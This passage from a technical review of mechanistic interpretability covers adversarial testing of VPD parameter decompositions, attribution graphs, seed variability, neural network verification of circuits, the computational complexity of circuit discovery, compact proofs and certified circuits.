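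A second example gives some independent support for the adversarial test. After "< u , v", the full model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention-output subcomponents lowers this to 0.015. In the graph for this prompt, removing the same layer's subcomponents lowers the probability to 0.021 under adversarial ablation, but leaves it at about 1 when the experimenters just switch off everything unneeded. Only the adversarial result matches the drop in the full model. But an adversary always pushes the probability down, so its results are more likely to match the full model when a removal is harmful than when it is harmless.

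### Comparing the prince

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis on "The prince lost his crown". The full model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The adversarial search kept 160 subcomponents, and with these the probability is 0.383 under adversarial ablation. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess graph, 95 appear at the same word in the prince graph. These shared subcomponents include the pathway from the verb "lost" but not the pathway for femaleness.

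Without the adversary, six subcomponents are also enough for the prince prompt. Those that carry information from "prince" are less specific to gender than their counterparts for "princess". When the experimenters ran the princess prompt with only the prince prompt's six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun by default and a female one only when there is positive evidence for it.

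Joining the two larger graphs would give 150 + 160 − 95 = 215 subcomponents, so the second prompt adds 65 although it differs from the first in only one word before the prediction. Part of this difference may come from the search rather than the model, because the search for the princess graph penalised importance almost twice as heavily. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the graphs but did not run the model on their union. Doing so would test the joining condition directly, and would be especially informative for the two small graphs because one promotes "her" and the other "his" on the same prompt.

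### How much robustness is too much?

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the whole decomposition by letting the adversary search for longer. The table shows how far the model's output then moved from the original.

| Steps taken by the adversary | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. With 160 or more steps, the ablated model is therefore far worse than this uniform model, even though the adversary can fully remove only subcomponents that are supposed to be irrelevant.

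But perfect robustness would be the wrong goal. In a model with superposition, inactive mechanisms add a little noise to each other's signals, and this noise normally averages out. Suppose 10,000 inactive subcomponents each change a logit by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards, so that the changes cancel. Random partial ablation typically shifts the logit by only about 0.3, but an adversary that removes only the downward changes shifts it by 50. Requiring robustness to this adversary would mean counting all 10,000 subcomponents as necessary, which would make a short explanation impossible.

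Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same ablation for all the texts in a batch, to stop it from exploiting such accidents. Noise that helps the adversary on one text should not help it on the others, so only systematic faults should remain. The figures in the table come from this restricted test, on batches of 128 texts, so by their reasoning noise on single texts is not a good explanation for the divergence of 40.2. They acknowledge that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and suspect that it could be made much more robust.

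They have no general answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest asking which ablations someone would realistically make. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove subcomponents needed in biology texts. The decomposition then has to be robust to that removal on other texts, but not to every ablation an optimiser could find. This is sensible for editing, but it limits the claim to the expected ablations and inputs.

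The relevant ablations for joining explanations are those that keep whatever parts of the model other inputs need and remove the rest. Neither the adversary nor random sampling concentrates on these ablations, so neither the 40.2 result nor the good results under random ablation establish whether joining works. Bushnaq and colleagues mention these ablations as a promising target for a better adversary.

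### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

The joining argument applies to sets of subcomponents, but an explanation also has to say how they affect each other. For the edges of their graphs, Bushnaq and colleagues use a gradient:

attribution from s to t = (∂aₜ/∂aₛ) × aₛ × gₛ

Here aₛ and aₜ measure how strongly the source and target subcomponents respond to their inputs, and gₛ is the source's importance. Blocking the gradient through all other subcomponents makes it measure only the source's direct effect on the target. The gradient is still a slope at one set of activations, and a saturated softmax can make it much too small.

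Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish their attribution graphs from a computational graph, which would give the rule for calculating each node's value from the values of earlier nodes. An attribution graph doesn't give these rules, so nobody can use it to calculate the model's output without the model itself.

The small network with y = min(1, a + b) shows why edges are harder to combine than sets of nodes. The gradient attribution from a to y is 0.8 on prompt P and 0 on prompt Q. Neither these values nor their average determines what happens on a new prompt. The rule min(1, a + b) covers every prompt, but it can't be recovered by combining the two edges.

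To find such rules, researchers would have to work out how subcomponents interact inside neurons and attention heads. Bushnaq and colleagues took a first look at the MLP blocks by estimating how often two subcomponents strongly drive the same neurons at the same time. In the first layer, most pairs interacted little, and many of the strong interactions were between related subcomponents or involved a few that interact with almost all the others. The second layer had many more strong interactions, which they think may mean that its decomposition went wrong. They call the measure crude, and it doesn't show how much an interaction affects the output.

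### Different runs find different pieces

Explanations can be joined in this way only if they use the same decomposition, and VPD produces noticeably different subcomponents from different random seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions subcomponents write to and 0.52 for the directions they read from, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole subcomponents it was 0.28. Ordinary transcoders, trained to reproduce each layer's output, scored 0.81, but transcoders trained on the model's final output scored slightly lower than VPD.

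This variation could be estimation error, which better training might reduce. But it could also arise because several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as the 85 circuits for XOR did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a general critique of the field's statistics, calls this non-identifiability. Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that many equally faithful decompositions exist. If so, a joined explanation could be accurate without being the only correct one, and a researcher shouldn't treat its pieces as *the* mechanisms of the model.

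### Criticism and later tests

In the comments on *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the online announcement of VPD, a reader objected that the method relies on each piece mattering at only a few tokens, while the mechanisms most worth finding, such as those behind deception, might be active much of the time. One of VPD's developers replied that the method can find mechanisms in constant use. In the second layer, for example, two subcomponents that make attention heads attend to recent tokens are important at 97% and nearly 100% of tokens. But the developer conceded that VPD would have difficulty telling mechanisms apart if a layer had many in use at every token. It is unknown how common such layers are in larger models.

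Two later studies reuse the decomposition of the same model, so they test its usefulness but do not replicate it. Both have ties to Goodfire, the interpretability company where VPD's lead developers work.

The first concerns how to group subcomponents from different matrices into larger mechanisms. VPD groups those that tend to be important at the same tokens. Mayner compared this with gradient-based groupings in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*. In 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms, grouping by shared importance recovered the mechanisms almost perfectly. It also did best on the language model. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", its selected groups alone restored 99.9% of the log-probability that "her" loses when every group is off. The groups from the gradient methods restored almost none. This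 supports VPD's grouping method, but the six subcomponents for the princess passed a similar test before failing against the adversary.

The second study, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, tests whether a subcomponent's label predicts what happens on other inputs. It used training to rescale a single subcomponent labelled as German, aiming to destroy the model's German while preserving its English. About four tokens of German text were enough to reduce the model's German to chance with little harm to its English. LoRA, a standard method that trains small additions to the weights, needed 32 tokens. The comparison favours the subcomponent, because the decomposition had already learned from far more German text.

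The effects on other languages are more informative, since the training did nothing to protect them. French and Spanish were almost unharmed, as expected from the label, while LoRA usually damaged both. But Italian was harmed too, and a check of the texts that activate the subcomponent showed that it was not purely German.

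## Can a claim be proved for every input in a region?

For some small networks, researchers can now prove that a circuit doesn't fail on any of the infinitely many inputs in a stated region. Tests on sampled prompts can show that a circuit fails, and an adversarial search can find failures that sampling misses, but neither can prove that no failures remain.

### What a verifier does

A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of an unacceptable output. It proves that no input in the region produces such an output, finds one that does, or runs out of time.

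Most current verifiers work with bounds. They use the range of each input to calculate a range for each later activation that contains every value the activation can take. If the final range excludes all unacceptable outputs, the claim is proved. If not, the range may just be too wide, so the verifier splits the problem into cases and tries again.

Suppose we want to prove a claim about the small network y = min(1, a + b), with a and b as its inputs. The claim is that a circuit containing only a stays within 0.15 of the full network whenever a is between 0.7 and 0.9 and b is between 0 and 0.1. The full network's output lies between 0.7 and 1, and the circuit's between 0.7 and 0.9. These ranges allow a difference of up to 0.3, so they don't prove the claim. The true maximum difference is 0.1, but comparing the ranges doesn't account for both outputs depending on the same a. If we split the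 range of a into four equal parts, the same comparison gives a bound of 0.15 in each part, which proves the claim.

Real verifiers use tighter bounds than these. For networks made of linear pieces, they can in principle determine whether a claim holds for every input in a region, but the time needed can grow exponentially with network size.

### Running the circuit beside the model

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to certify two properties of circuits. A circuit is input-robust if it matches the model at every point of a continuous region Z, with the rest of the network fixed at constant values α, such as zero:

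|f_C(z | rest = α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ, for every z in Z

Here f_G is the model's output, f_C is the circuit's output and δ is the tolerance. The region might contain every image in which each pixel differs by at most ε from the corresponding pixel in a given photograph.

A circuit is patching-robust if it matches the model on a given input x for every set of values that the ablated parts can reach on inputs in Z:

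|f_C(x | rest = α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ, for every α reachable from Z

In the small network, the output on prompt P stays between 0.8 and 0.9 as b varies from 0 to 0.1. Over that range, the circuit containing only a is therefore patching-robust on P with a tolerance of 0.1.

Verifiers normally analyse one network, but both definitions compare two, so Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the model half runs on z, which varies over the region, and the circuit half runs on x. The model half passes the activations of its non-circuit parts to the circuit half, and the verifier compares the circuit's output with the model's known output on x.

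To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole model and goes through its parts from the last layer to the first. It removes a part only if the verifier can prove that what remains still meets the condition. This is similar to the pruning algorithm ACDC, except that ACDC decides what to remove by measuring the effect on prompts.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to show that "minimal" can mean four different things. It has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes:

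v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR. The output is the XOR of all six nodes, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Pairs of equal nodes cancel, so the output is always x₂. A circuit counts as faithful only if it outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

| Kind of faithful circuit | Requirement | Example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
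| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks it | v₁, v₆ | Removing v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Removing v₂ and v₃ together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ | A smaller circuit elsewhere, v₁ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ | Nothing smaller |

Removing nodes one at a time can stop long before it reaches the smallest circuit. Starting from all six nodes, the search can remove only v₆. Removing v₁ leaves an output of 0, and removing any of the other four leaves nothing to cancel its twin. The search therefore ends with five nodes, whichever order it tries them in, although v₁ alone is enough. Hadad and colleagues present these five as a quasi-minimal circuit, but by their own definition it is also locally minimal.

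The search can't get stuck in this way if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network lacks this property, called monotonicity, because v₁ is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds when a circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, provided that the patching region contains the input region and any mixture of reachable activations is also reachable. Adding a part then only sets it to a value that the patching test already allowed. The second condition is hard to meet because two neurons that take input from the same pixels usually can't vary independently.

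### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard such searches are for MLPs. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any circuit with at most a given number of neurons reproduces the model's output on one input. Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case.

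If the circuit has to match the model on all inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is believed to be harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out every possible counterexample. The problem is still hard for shallow networks, and approximating the size of the smallest circuit is hard too.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for one input is easy by comparison. The researcher puts the parts in order and removes the first half. If the circuit still works, the researcher tries removing more, and if it fails, fewer, until removing one more part breaks the circuit. With 72 parts, this takes at most seven tests, even though there are 2⁷² possible circuits. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is suited to finding this weaker kind of circuit, which would help explain why published circuits often contain parts they don't need. Their hardness results concern the worst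 case, so a particular trained network could be easier to search.

In a very small network, researchers can sometimes prove that a faithful circuit is the smallest possible. Hadad and colleagues looked for groups of up to three neurons whose joint removal breaks the full model. If the test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one neuron from each such group, which sets a lower limit on its size. Some circuits found by removing one neuron at a time matched this limit. In a network with 31 neurons, the search for groups took thousands of verifier queries per image.

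### Results on image models

Hadad and colleagues tested input robustness on four vision models. They searched for a separate circuit for each batch of three images, letting every pixel change by up to a fixed amount. The circuits consist of neurons in the digit model and, in the other three, convolutional filters, which detect a small pattern anywhere in an image. For comparison, they repeated the search with a sampling-based test that checked only the three unchanged images.

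| Model | Parts | Radius | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled circuits that are robust | Verified circuit: size | Time to find verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 31 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

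All the verified circuits are robust by construction, and they are only slightly larger than those from the sampling-based search, which took less than half a second. That search was a weak baseline because it used no altered images. A search that attacked each candidate circuit with altered images would probably find robust circuits more often, but it would not prove them robust.

The gap also depends on what counts as a match. In the digit experiment, the circuit's logit for the correct class had to stay within 2 of the model's. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the winning class to keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed.

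The regions are tiny. At a radius of 0.015, the altered CIFAR-10 images look almost identical to the originals. A larger region needs a larger circuit. For digits at a radius of 0.05, the verified circuit keeps an average of 28.75 of the network's 31 neurons, so it explains very little.

In the patching experiments, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation were robust, depending on the model and the ablation. The verified circuits were of similar size, but on CIFAR-10 they included 65.6 of 72 filters and took 90 minutes to compute. The reported percentages exclude the 31% of CIFAR-10 comparisons on which the verifier ran out of time.

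Patching robustness over such a small region is weaker than it sounds. The replacement activations come from slightly altered versions of the same image, so the parts outside the circuit keep nearly their normal values. With a radius of zero, the values would not change, and a circuit with no parts would pass. In one run that tested both kinds of robustness together, the search did return an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded. The certificate therefore shows that small changes in the parts outside the circuit don't matter, but the model may still need those parts.

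### Compact proofs

A proof can cover a model's whole input space if the space is finite and the model is simple enough. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP block. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a model's exact accuracy can be found by running it on all of them. The average across the models is 99.92%. Gross and colleagues asked how much of that accuracy they could prove with less computation by using an explanation of how the model works.

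The explanation is that the head puts much more weight on larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4.

| Proof | What it checks | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | Pairs of numbers, using the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

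The cubic proof works because the head's output is a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence. The shorter proofs replace parts of the calculation with the explanation, for example by treating the weight on a number as depending only on its size. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst possible value, a step Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation".

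The proven accuracy therefore measures the explanation as well as the model. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter when the simplified account of attention fitted the model better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. The proven accuracy is still an average, but it covers every possible input and so has no sampling error.

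The main obstacle is that worst-case errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed that their errors combined in the worst way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became useless. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) meets the same problem in a larger model. It shows how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, which describes all of a model's layers with one shared set of features, so that nobody has to write a new proof by hand for each task. The error limit grows from layer to layer:

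limit after this layer = K × (limit after the previous layer) + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the error after four layers is at most 4. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gives meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer, but not for the whole model.

### Why text and large transformers are harder

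An image can change by any small amount, but a prompt changes by whole tokens, and no token lies between "Mary" and "John". A very small region around a prompt's embeddings contains no other prompt, so a proof for that region covers only one real input. A region large enough to contain other prompts consists mostly of points that match no text, so a circuit may fail the test in that region even if it passes on every real prompt there.

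Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, build regions from synonyms. If ten words in a sentence each have five possible versions, there are nearly 10 million combinations. Instead of listing every combination, they let each word's embedding be any weighted average of its synonyms' embeddings. This region contains all the combinations, along with many points that aren't text. Ladner and Althoff test sparse autoencoders and transcoders rather than circuits, using verifiers to bound how far the replacement can differ from the original model at one layer.

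The region could not be carried through a whole language model because the bounds become too wide as they pass through the attention and MLP blocks. Instead, a new region was drawn at each layer around the activations from a sample of altered sentences. The proof covers everything in that region, but the region may not contain the activations for every combination of synonyms.

In layer 6 of GPT-2, training a sparse autoencoder with verification in mind lowered the proven upper bound on its error by about 90%. But only two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the region. GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time.

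A different kind of certificate does work for circuits in GPT-2 small. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify that a circuit stays the same when someone adds, removes or replaces a few of the examples used to find it. They repeatedly delete random examples, run an existing circuit-finding method on the rest, and keep a part only if it appears in more than a share τ of the results. If each example has a probability p of deletion, the decision to keep the part holds, with a chosen statistical confidence, for up to

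r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

edits, rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. This directly addresses the instability that Méloux and colleagues found when they resampled prompts. It needs no bounds on the network's activations, which is why it works for a language model, but it certifies only which parts the method selects. Those parts could be perfectly stable and still fail to match the model on a new prompt.
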